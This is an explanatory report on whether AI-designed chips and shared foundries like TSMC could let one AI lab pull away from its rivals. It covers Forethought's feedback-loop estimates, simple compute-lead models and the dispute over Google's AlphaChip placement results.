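# AI-accelerated chip design and shared chip factories: could better hardware let one AI lab pull away from its rivals?

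## How an AI chip is made, and why chips might limit a leading lab

AI-accelerated chip design is the use of AI systems to design the processors that train and run AI systems. Engineers have used software to lay out chips for decades. Companies known for their AI models now design chips too, and use those models in the work. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom presented Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, and OpenAI (2026) said its own models had sped up parts of the design. OpenAI has no chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Jalapeño (Fortune, 2026) and the chips of OpenAI's main competitors.

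Suppose one AI lab has better algorithms than its rivals, and its models can also design better chips. Those chips could widen its lead by letting it run better models, which could design still better chips. But hardware could also hold the lab back. The lab has to wait months for a factory to make each design, it gets only part of the factory's output, and its rivals may soon buy the same improvement from the same suppliers.

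Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so doubling software efficiency helps a lab as much as doubling its stock of chips. Escape means that one developer gains a lead so large that its rivals together can no longer hold it in check. This standard is demanding because it counts the rivals together. If the leading lab holds 20% of all AI compute and its rivals hold 80%, its software must be four times as efficient as theirs to match their combined effective compute. At a 10% share, the factor is nine, close to an order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten.

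Three feedback loops could raise effective compute. In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms, which produce better AI on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the design or manufacturing process of chips, and the better chips lead to better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building and running more factories. Forethought, a research organisation, estimated the strength of all three loops in 2025. A lab can run the software loop in data centers it already has, but both chip loops depend on other companies' factories.

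### From an idea to a data center

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A custom chip is an accelerator that a company designs for its own use. According to *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs processors, bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers. Estimates for the design work alone are not much shorter, at one and a half to two years for a custom chip designed from scratch (Tom's Hardware) or two to three years from concept to finished design (HotHardware, *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*).

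Engineers first design the chip's architecture, deciding how many calculating units it will have, how much memory to place beside them and how data will move between the two. A lab's knowledge of its own models is most useful at this stage. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, said his team designed the Jalapeño chip around the memory movement, networking and serving patterns of frontier models.

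Engineers then write code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes what the chip's circuits will do before anyone lays them out. They rarely write all of it themselves, because design teams save time by using ready-made blocks from other firms (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security*).

Verification, which means checking that the design behaves as specified, is the largest part of chip design. It took roughly half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants. That is 12 to 18 months of a two- to three-year design project, much of it in parallel with writing the RTL. The survey covers many kinds of chip, so the share for AI accelerators may differ.

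Physical layout comes next. Software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, and engineers use other tools to place the gates and route the wires between them, while checking speed, power and area. Published figures for this stage alone are hard to find. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives a hypothetical breakdown of a chip project in which this stage takes a fifth of the total time, and architecture and RTL together take 15%.

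Every step up to this point is intellectual work that AI could in principle speed up. But simulations and layout runs still require machine time and software licences, and Wang points out that an AI agent can produce more candidate designs than the checking tools or the engineers can get through.

Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Mistakes are common, and fixing one after tape-out is expensive because a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars. Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found that only 14% of projects produced a chip that worked as needed on the first manufacturing attempt, and Siemens EDA found a further decline in 2026. Companies reported these results themselves, and Siemens sells verification tools, but even if the true rate were much higher, many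 projects would still need a second manufacturing run.

The first physical stage is wafer processing, in which machines in a fab, or chip factory, build up circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. This takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, which Yinug wrote for the US chip industry association during the 2021 shortage. Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting, according to an article on EmbeddedRelated, an engineering site. Better scheduling could shorten the wait, but a fab that keeps its very expensive machines busy will always have some wafers queuing for them.

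Workers then test the wafers and cut them into separate dies. In *Methodology*, its account of how it tracks chip supply, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that this takes one to four weeks. The next step is advanced packaging. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, joins the processor dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI accelerators need to supply data to their calculating units quickly enough. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. Packaging can't begin until the memory is available, so a shortage of HBM leaves finished processor dies unused.

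These figures total 23 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to tested accelerator. That fits reasonably well with Yinug's figure of up to 26 weeks for chips in general, and with the range of 12 weeks to more than six months given by ECIA, a trade association for electronic components.

The first chips back from the factory are samples. Engineers test them in a lab to find out whether the design works in silicon, while the foundry works on its yield, the proportion of chips without fatal defects. Yinug allowed about 24 weeks for raising yield and volume. The pressure is greater for AI chips, and TrendForce (2025) reported that, according to a TSMC executive, the time from final design to mass production and packaging had fallen from seven quarters to three. A newspaper account of the same talk, reposted on SemiWiki, also gives three quarters but describes a reduction of only 30%, which would put the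 old figure at a little over four. Three quarters is therefore the safer number to use, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. TSMC shortened the time by committing money early to build capacity and order equipment while the chip was still in development, which did not require an AI designer.

In the last step, installation, server makers mount the accelerators on boards and racks, and data-center operators connect them to power, cooling and networks. As one rough example of the timing, OpenAI had Jalapeño samples running models in its lab in June 2026 and planned the first deployment by the end of the year, about six months later, with volume production in between.

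The table shows how much time faster design work could save. It uses the middle scenario from Wang's hypothetical project and assumes the project originally takes 100 weeks.

| Stage | Kind of work | Original weeks | Assumed speed-up | Weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | Intellectual | 15 | 4× | 3.8 |
| Verification and debugging | Intellectual | 35 | 2× | 17.5 |
| Integration and physical layout checks | Intellectual | 20 | 1.25× | 16.0 |
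| Wafer processing, packaging, production test | Physical | 20 | 1.03× | 19.4 |
| Testing whether the finished chip works as intended | Both | 10 | 1.2× | 8.3 |
| Extra record-keeping and review | Intellectual | 0 | none | 3.0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 68.0 |

Writing the design four times as fast and checking it twice as fast would shorten the whole project by about a third. Wang invented both the shares and the speed-ups to show how the answer depends on them, and neither is an industry average. Even if AI cut the first three rows to zero, the other rows would still take 30 weeks, so the project would be at most 3.3 times as fast.

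AI could soften that limit by verifying designs better, not just faster. A bug that survives past tape-out sends the project through the physical stages again, so catching it earlier could save months in the factory as well. Wang thinks avoiding these repeats may matter more than speeding up any single stage. A lab can also begin its next design while the foundry is making the last one. Fabrication then delays each generation of chips but doesn't limit how many generations the lab can design in a year, although the lab learns late what went wrong with the previous one.

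### Who does which part

No AI developer carries out all these stages. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators and sell them. Google and Amazon design their own, and OpenAI has joined them. For most custom chips, a design-service firm turns the customer's architecture into a layout that a foundry can manufacture. Broadcom does this for Google's TPUs, and Amazon uses Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI did the core design for Jalapeño and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge.

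The designers and their partners design and check chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, sold mainly by Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. TSMC then makes the wafers and usually packages the chips with HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. ASML, a Dutch equipment maker, is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. It sells them to foundries and memory makers. Even an AI lab with an excellent chip design and plenty of money would have no quick way to make working accelerators with one.

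Competitors therefore depend on the same few suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has around 90% of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity. Competitors' chips often even share a process node, the generation of manufacturing technology. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 on TSMC's N3 node, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places OpenAI's chip on TSMC's 3-nanometre process too. Moving away from TSMC is hard because CoWoS belongs to TSMC, a design made for one foundry's process needs substantial rework for another's, and a new leading-edge fab takes years to build.

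The supplier that limits production can change. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the remaining wafers went into phones and other products. A lab with a better processor design would have run short of packaging and memory that year well before it ran short of logic wafers. In 2026, N3 wafers became scarce as well.

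Shared suppliers tend to spread improvements among their customers. Tom's Hardware attributes part of Broadcom's speed to its reuse of logic across customers' chips, so OpenAI benefits from engineering that earlier clients paid for, and later clients may benefit from OpenAI's. A vendor that builds a better AI tool for designing chips will want to sell it to everybody. If TSMC raises its yield on a process node, every customer using that node gets more working chips per wafer.

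Labs that use the same factory can still get unequal shares of its output. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, observes that a company with a global cloud business and a large customer base can reserve scarce processors and spread the cost over many services. According to Fortune's description of its strategy, OpenAI expects the company that first secures the most infrastructure to win. A lab could therefore pull ahead in hardware by outbidding its rivals for ordinary chips, without using AI-designed ones, and outsiders could easily confuse this with an advantage from better chip design.

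### Three tests for a claimed gain

Whether AI-designed chips bring a lab closer to pulling away from its rivals depends on the time saved, the compute added, and how long rivals take to get the same gain.

Time saved means time taken off the whole path to working chips in a data center, and it depends heavily on when counting starts. OpenAI counts nine months from Jalapeño's initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs for SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring of the team. Both figures can be right, but neither shows how much of the speed came from AI rather than from experienced engineers and Broadcom's existing designs.

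The compute a lab gains from a better chip is the improvement per chip multiplied by the number of chips it can get. If a lab replaces a quarter of its chips with new ones that perform twice as well, its total compute rises by 25%. An excellent design may therefore add less compute than a mediocre one made in bulk if the foundry allocates it few wafers. Performance per watt matters when electricity is the limit, and performance per wafer matters when foundry capacity is.

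How soon rivals catch up depends on what was improved. A lab can keep a new architecture to itself until rivals study the chip or hire its engineers, but an improvement to a commercial design tool reaches rivals as soon as they install the new version. If a lab finishes a chip six months early and its competitors can do the same three months later, it has three months to use the extra compute, and much of that time may pass while the chips are still in the fab.

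## A model of the three feedback loops: Forethought's 2025 analysis

A better chip gives a lab a one-time gain. The gain is much larger if AI running on the new chip can design an even better one, and if each cycle is faster than the last. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to assess how likely this is for each of the three loops. They define an intelligence explosion as a very rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by AI systems, without setting an exact threshold for its speed. Better software alone might produce one, or it might also take better chips, and perhaps more factories too.

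Most of Forethought's estimates are for a future in which AI has taken over all the research in a field. Forethought based the numbers on historical trends and its own judgement, and calls many of them very rough.

### Which loop starts first

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI labs can train their models on records of their own researchers' work. Labs also see results from software research quickly, which gives them a reason to start there.

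Chip research is also mostly thinking, but engineers at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML learn much of it from experienced colleagues. None of these people work at AI labs, so an AI developer would struggle to get the training data. The tasks are also more varied, and engineers often need physical experiments to test their ideas. Chip production comes last because it needs robots that can build and run factories, and even mine the raw materials.

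Developments since then fit the start of this order. The AI developer Anthropic reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as evidence that software research is being automated quickly.

The loops also have different delays. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, and a lab can improve an existing model faster. Better chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because factories have to adopt it and then print a useful number of chips, and building new factories takes years.

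| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Room left before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI labs | About 3 months | 50% | 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, foundries and equipment makers | Many months | 65% | 6 OOMs |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running fabs | Years | 80% | 5 OOMs with energy captured on Earth |

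The delay for chips comes mostly from the time it takes to make enough of them. According to Davidson and colleagues, a fab can start printing a new design within weeks, but the first few chips barely change a lab's total compute. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so they estimate that the industry needs about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A lab could benefit sooner if it put a larger share of its chips into its biggest training runs.

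"Within weeks" is also only when production begins, and the finished accelerators follow roughly half a year later.

Some chip research takes much longer to pay off. When ASML improves its lithography machines, it has to build the new machines and a foundry has to install them before chips get better. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that "months" was too short for this kind of improvement because it often requires new fabs, and the authors agreed. The paper's appendix separates ASML's research from chip design, but the main estimate uses one delay for the whole loop.

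### When progress keeps getting faster

Replacing human researchers with AI would speed up progress at first. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research. In the companion note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) measure these returns with r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. They use cumulative input because today's technology depends on all the research that came before it, so doubling the workforce doesn't immediately double the quality of chips.

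Progress accelerates if r > 1. Let I be the total research done so far and H the quality of the chips, with H proportional to I^r. If AI does all the research, and better chips let it do proportionally more, then I grows at a speed proportional to I^r. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to I^(r−1), which rises over time only if r is above 1. Each doubling of research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is a quarter as long at r = 3 and about 1.4 times as long at r = 0.5.

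For chips, Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of hardware R&D inputs has led to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, which means 32 times as many calculations for the same money. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip.) That gives r = 5 for all inputs together. The companion note then adjusts the figure in several steps:

- It assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of hardware R&D inputs, which cuts r to about 3.
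- It doubles r to about 6, because a lab with better chips can run more copies of its AI and also train a smarter one.
- It lowers r to about 4, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first.
- It lowers r again, by an amount it doesn't state, because some experts think current chip technology is close to fundamental limits.

Forethought concludes that r is still "comfortably above 1". The 60% step is probably the weakest, because it assumes that more thinking can partly make up for a lack of test wafers and laboratory equipment, however much thinking there already is. If physical experiments limit the pace of chip research, a huge number of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results, and r would be lower.

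Davidson and colleagues put the odds of acceleration at about 65% for chip technology alone and 75% for chip technology and software together. The values of r add up across loops, so if r were 0.6 for software and 0.7 for chips, neither loop would accelerate by itself, but the two together would. The combined odds are only ten points higher partly because whatever keeps one loop from accelerating would often hold back the other. For example, r would be low for both if smarter AI didn't help much with research.

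These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They also apply to the AI industry as a whole and don't model competition between labs, so the 65% chance that chip progress accelerates is not the chance that one lab gets ahead.

The calculation also ignores delays, treating every chip improvement as if it reached all chips immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much delays matter. He describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the research that sustains Moore's law, the long-running trend for chip density to double about every two years. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. In the model, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

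Ord thinks real chips could not do this. Sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital, and a manufacturer can only bring out new generations so quickly. He calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time, and proves that if this time has a minimum, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in a finite time. For a chip lab, the minimum includes the months that wafers spend in the fab. If the lab designs its next chip during those months, it has to use AI running on its old chips.

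Davidson, Halperin and colleagues later formalized the theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and only 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years. This suggests that a little automation outside software could add a lot. But infinite growth is a sign that the model no longer describes reality, so the six years are not a forecast for chips.

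### How much better chips can get

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) with the current kind of technology, and by 6 in total if engineers approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires for an ordinary computing step. For software, their main text gives about 12 OOMs of remaining improvement and their summary gives 13, with wide uncertainty in both cases.

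Forethought treats 3 OOMs of effective compute as equal to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the room left in current chip technology would provide about two-thirds of such a jump. AI researchers could use it up quickly. At r = 4, making chips 100 times better would take only about three times as much cumulative research as humans have done so far. Returns would have to fall as chips approached the limit, and further progress would need a new kind of chip, which existing factories might not be able to make.

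One commenter pointed out that the estimates of these limits are far more speculative for software and chip technology than for chip production, where the upper end depends on the sun's well-known energy output. Another thought the software figure was implausibly high because evolution has already made early human learning very efficient. Forethought also accepted a criticism of how it measured chip progress. It had counted calculations per unit of energy to get a clean estimate, but this measure misses other ways chips can improve.

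### Why Moore's law needed so many researchers

A well-known finding seems to contradict the claim that chip research has high returns. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their finding that semiconductor research productivity falls by about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

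But chips improved far more than 18-fold over that time. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from a careers-advice organisation, the number of transistors on a chip grew about a million times between 1971 and 2011. An 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings, and a millionfold rise in transistors is about 20. That is nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, in line with Forethought's figure. (Bloom and colleagues count the researchers working each year, while Forethought uses cumulative research, but under steady growth both rise at the same rate.)

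Both findings can therefore be true. With a fixed number of researchers, chip progress slows down. Historically, the number of researchers doubled about every ten years while chips doubled about every two. If AI did the research and the number of AI researchers doubled whenever chips did, research effort would grow five times as fast as it has, and progress would accelerate.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to Bloom and colleagues, goes further and questions the word "harder". By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. It argues that doubling that density again is a much bigger achievement than the first doubling, so needing 25 times as many people isn't surprising. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related argument that automated researchers could outweigh the growing difficulty of research, but leaves open whether they will.

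The size of the returns is uncertain, because two similar-sounding estimates differ widely. 80,000 Hours says that doubling investment has led to a fivefold increase in computing power, which is a bit more than two doublings. Forethought's estimate is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. The 80,000 Hours figure is based on the overall productivity of the semiconductor industry, for which r is 2.5. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls to 1.5. That is still above 1, but slow experiments or physical limits could more easily push it below 1.

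Moore's law is also hard to apply to a single AI lab, because it describes density, which comes mainly from manufacturing processes that foundries and equipment makers improve. A lab that designs its own chips gets higher density by paying for a newer process node, and its rivals can pay for the same node. Forethought's estimate of returns doesn't separate design from manufacturing. An AI lab can control the design of its chips and get a new one into production fairly quickly, but much of the historical evidence for high returns comes from work that TSMC and ASML do for the whole industry.

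### What newer economic models say about hardware

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build economic models of AI improving AI, but say little about AI-designed chips. They cite Bloom and colleagues on semiconductors as an example of progress slowing unless research effort keeps growing. Their basic model holds compute fixed. In a fuller version, better AI earns more money, which buys more compute, but AI isn't used to improve the chips. They leave a hardware research sector to future work, so their results neither support nor contradict Forethought's 65%.

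They do estimate the strength of the software loop, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their best data suggests about 9%. That figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. In early 2025, when the index was 16 points lower, the benefit was close to zero. They think the engineers overestimated the benefit, but also that each new point raises productivity by more than the last.

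METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation where two of the economists work, published their comments on the paper. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues excluded the loop through revenue and compute from the calculation, partly because they expect that loop to be slower.

80,000 Hours thinks there is better evidence for this slower loop than for the software loop. Frontier AI companies' compute has been growing three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue four- to fivefold. If each extra chip earns more than it costs, a company can keep growing by buying ordinary chips, even if AI doesn't help design them.

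### A chip lead in a growing fleet

A simple example with invented numbers shows why a better chip is worth less to a lab than it first seems. Two labs each have 1 unit of compute. Each can buy ordinary chips that add 1 unit in the first year and 2 in the second, so each lab's total compute doubles every year, in line with Forethought's estimate for the whole industry. One lab, the leader, then designs a chip that gives twice as much compute per wafer.

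In the first year the leader adds 2 units and the rival adds 1. The leader now has 3 units to the rival's 2, so a chip twice as good has made its fleet only one and a half times as large as the rival's. In the second year the leader adds 4 units, for a total of 7. If the rival still has only ordinary chips, it adds 2 and has 4. If it has an equally good chip by then, it also adds 4 and has 6.

If the leader gets only half as many wafers as its rival, its better chip adds just 1 unit in the first year, and the labs end the year level at 2 to 2. How the factory allocates wafers, which became a real issue in TSMC's 2026 shortage, can therefore cancel the whole design advantage.

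A software improvement works differently because the leader can use it on every chip it already owns. If its software becomes twice as efficient, its effective compute goes from 1 unit to 2 right away.

| Leader's advantage | Leader : rival after year one | After year two |
|---|---|---|
| Chip twice as good, rival never catches up | 3 : 2 | 7 : 4 |
| Chip twice as good, rival has an equal chip a year later | 3 : 2 | 7 : 6 |
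| Chip twice as good, but half as many wafers each year | 2 : 2 | 4 : 4 |
| Software twice as efficient, rival never catches up | 4 : 2 | 8 : 4 |
| Software twice as efficient, rival copies it after a year | 4 : 2 | 8 : 8 |

The software lead is bigger but can disappear faster, because a rival that copies an algorithm can use it on its whole fleet of chips. A rival that copies a chip design still has its old chips, so the leader keeps a small advantage that shrinks as both fleets grow.

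Even if the rival never gets the new chip, a single improvement only moves the ratio toward 2 to 1. Suppose instead that the leader doubles the quality of its chips every year, and the rival matches each doubling a year later. After three years, with ordinary purchases still doubling, the leader has 43 units and the rival has 22. The ratio is still just under 2 to 1 because the leader remains only one year of progress ahead.

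The lead would grow if each year brought a bigger improvement than the last. If chips got ten times better in a year, being a year ahead could give a lab a nearly tenfold advantage. Ord makes the same point about AI in general. If AI speeds up its own development, a rival a few months behind falls further behind in capability. With chips, though, the leader gets this benefit only as fast as it can replace its existing chips.

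Pulling away is even harder with more than one rival. If five equal labs get the same number of wafers and one has a chip twice as good, that lab's fleet approaches only half the combined computing power of the other four.

### Who gains power when chips matter

Davidson and colleagues conclude that power would be more spread out if AI progress depended on better chips. In an intelligence explosion that needs only software, the owners of existing chips and the best algorithms are in control. Most of these owners are in the United States. If the explosion were large enough, one country or even one company could get very far ahead.

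If progress also needs better chips, the companies that make them gain influence because they can affect the speed of the cycle. Forethought expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to matter in that case. If progress also needs many more factories, power spreads to mining, construction and energy companies, and to countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

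This seems right about countries, but it is less clear for AI labs. TSMC could supply all the labs, which would limit any one lab's lead, or it could sign an exclusive deal with the highest bidder. A lab that earned a lot from a software lead could spend the money reserving factory capacity, and the suppliers' power would then help the leader. Having more companies involved makes it harder for one lab to pull away only if some of them are willing to supply its rivals.

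### What if software decides the race first?

The strongest objection is that better chips may arrive too late to matter. Software improvements don't need a factory, so a lab could get very far ahead while its new chips were still being made. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, argues that the first AI systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months, using a fixed amount of compute.

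Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, focus on software for the same reason. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for several areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If a lab then waited nine months for a new chip to go from final design to mass production, it would see as much software progress in that time as more than seven years would bring at today's pace.

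Even in that case, chips would still matter. In a year and a half, a foundry could bring two finished designs into mass production, one after the other, if each took nine months. Davidson and colleagues point out that the lab with the most chips and the best algorithms at the start can run the software explosion fastest. A better chip would therefore help if it reached data centers before the explosion, but might not if it was still being manufactured.

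The objection also depends on software progress continuing without more compute, which is uncertain. Some researchers expect several years of progress in a single year, while others think that ideas will get too hard to find or that new algorithms will need too much compute to test (Ho and Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025). Chan and colleagues say the limited data rules out a software explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows yet whether they do.

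Some algorithms may also be useful only to labs with enough compute to run them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to benefit from the better algorithms. Raising T to 20 as well makes it 400. Under this formula, a lab with excellent algorithms would need more or better chips to use them fully. Cunningham and colleagues add that today's algorithms may depend on scale only because labs have had plenty of compute to design them for. If so, labs could find other algorithms that don't depend on scale.

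Davidson and colleagues consider it plausible that software will improve rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slow down, after which chips would drive progress. Whether the leader would still be ahead by then depends on how big its lead was before the slowdown. If it had gained a decisive military or economic advantage, the later chip race might not matter. Otherwise, rivals could catch up by reaching the same software plateau, and hardware could decide who led next. Chan and colleagues think both outcomes are possible. They warn that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, but add that the spread of AI technology could help preserve checks on power.

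80,000 Hours describes two camps. One expects an explosion over 3 to 12 months that begins with algorithms. The other expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. AI-designed chips matter much more to a lab's lead if the second camp is right.

Software could also help the leader by speeding up the hardware loop. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to cut the delays in chip development and factory construction. Hardware progress would then be fast from the start. To illustrate how fast production could eventually get, they note that fruit flies can double their population, and therefore their number of brains, in about a day, although they acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs.

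Manufacturing time would be harder to cut than design time, and the leading lab would need the foundry's help to cut it. A lab whose AI found a way to halve the time wafers spend at TSMC would have to persuade TSMC to use it, and TSMC could then make chips faster for the lab's rivals too.

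## Google's TPUs: AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Since 2020, Google has used AI to help design its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips on which it trains its Gemini models. No other frontier AI developer has done this for as long. Google's engineers have used AlphaChip, which arranges components on a chip, and AlphaEvolve, which rewrites code, including the code that describes a chip's circuits. Google's chips are the first place to check whether AI-designed hardware is already giving one lab a growing lead.

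### How AlphaChip places components

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks, such as memory controllers and network links. A block contains macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and a much larger number of small standard cells. Engineers need good positions for the macros before they can finish placing the cells and routing the wires. Poor positions lead to long wires, which slow the chip down and waste power, or to too many wires crowded into one area.

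Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reinforcement learning problem, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. In the version that Google later released, the process has four steps:

1. The software divides the chip area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. The AI places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell, like moves in a board game.
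3. Once all the macros are down, a conventional algorithm positions the clusters.
4. The software calculates a cost from the estimated wire length, density and congestion. The reward is the negative of this cost, so a cheaper layout earns a higher reward.

The AI gets no reward until the layout is complete, so it has to learn which early moves lead to a good final layout. The reward is only a quick estimate of the layout's quality. To find the real speed, power and area, engineers have to run the layout through tools that route every wire.

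According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier TPU generations before it lays out a new one, and a neural network that processes the connections between components lets it apply that training to new designs. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without prior training to get close to the results it reached in 6 hours with it. If prior training helps this much, a company with years of its own layouts has an advantage over a newcomer.

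*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. These chips went to the foundry in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, respectively. Google also adopted 7 layouts for Axion, its general-purpose data-center processor, in 2024. The paper calls the three TPUs "additional" generations, which suggests that an earlier one also used AlphaChip. It also reports that with each generation AlphaChip handled a larger share of the blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin.

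AlphaChip saves time, but not much compared with the length of the whole project. Google DeepMind says it produces layouts in hours, instead of the weeks or months human engineers need. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to design, make and deploy a TPU at two to three years. If AlphaChip took two months off a 30-month project, the project would be about 7% shorter, or less than that if engineers could have done other work while they waited for the layouts. A long time can also pass after the layout stage. TPU v5p's AlphaChip layouts taped out in September 2021, but the same paper dates the chip to 2023, at least 15 months later.

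### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

In June 2021 the team published the method in *Nature*. They claimed that in under six hours it could produce layouts that matched or beat those of human designers on power, performance and area. Critics have argued ever since that older methods do better.

The first challenge came in 2022, when a second group at Google, including the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, reported that a well-built version of simulated annealing beat the new method. This decades-old technique makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on it also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's open-source code and reached a similar conclusion. Markov then used both studies in a critical review for *Communications of the ACM*.

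Goldie and colleagues replied that an internal committee had rejected the 2022 study because its data didn't support its conclusions. They also complained that Markov's review hadn't disclosed that he had co-written that study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Kahng also had a stake in the dispute, as senior author of RePlAce, an older placement program that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat, and Goldie and colleagues were defending their own invention.

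Their technical objections to Kahng's test matter more. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) revises the study to answer those objections and includes work up to late 2025.

| Google's objection to the 2023 test | What the critics did in the revised test |
|---|---|
| The AI had no practice on other blocks | Started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and also trained their own |
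| 26 processes gathered experience, against Google's 512 | Used 256, and argued that having fewer only slows training down |
| 8 GPUs, against Google's 16 | Kept 8, but matched the number of examples Google used per training step |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the suggested number of training rounds to 400, and repeated failed runs on the largest designs |
| The test designs used old 45- and 12-nanometre technology | Added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's own public example |

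Simulated annealing and human experts still did better than AlphaChip and used far less computing power. The critics had also improved their annealing program, but with techniques available long before 2021. This is strong evidence that the public version of AlphaChip isn't the best tool for the public test designs.

The tests by Cheng and colleagues don't settle how well AlphaChip works inside Google. They note that, as of November 2025, Google still hadn't fully released the data and code behind the *Nature* results, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on Google's own blocks. They also left out a newer option in Google's code that combines the AI with a conventional placement program, because they wanted to test the original claims. Google's engineers may now be using something better than the version that lost.

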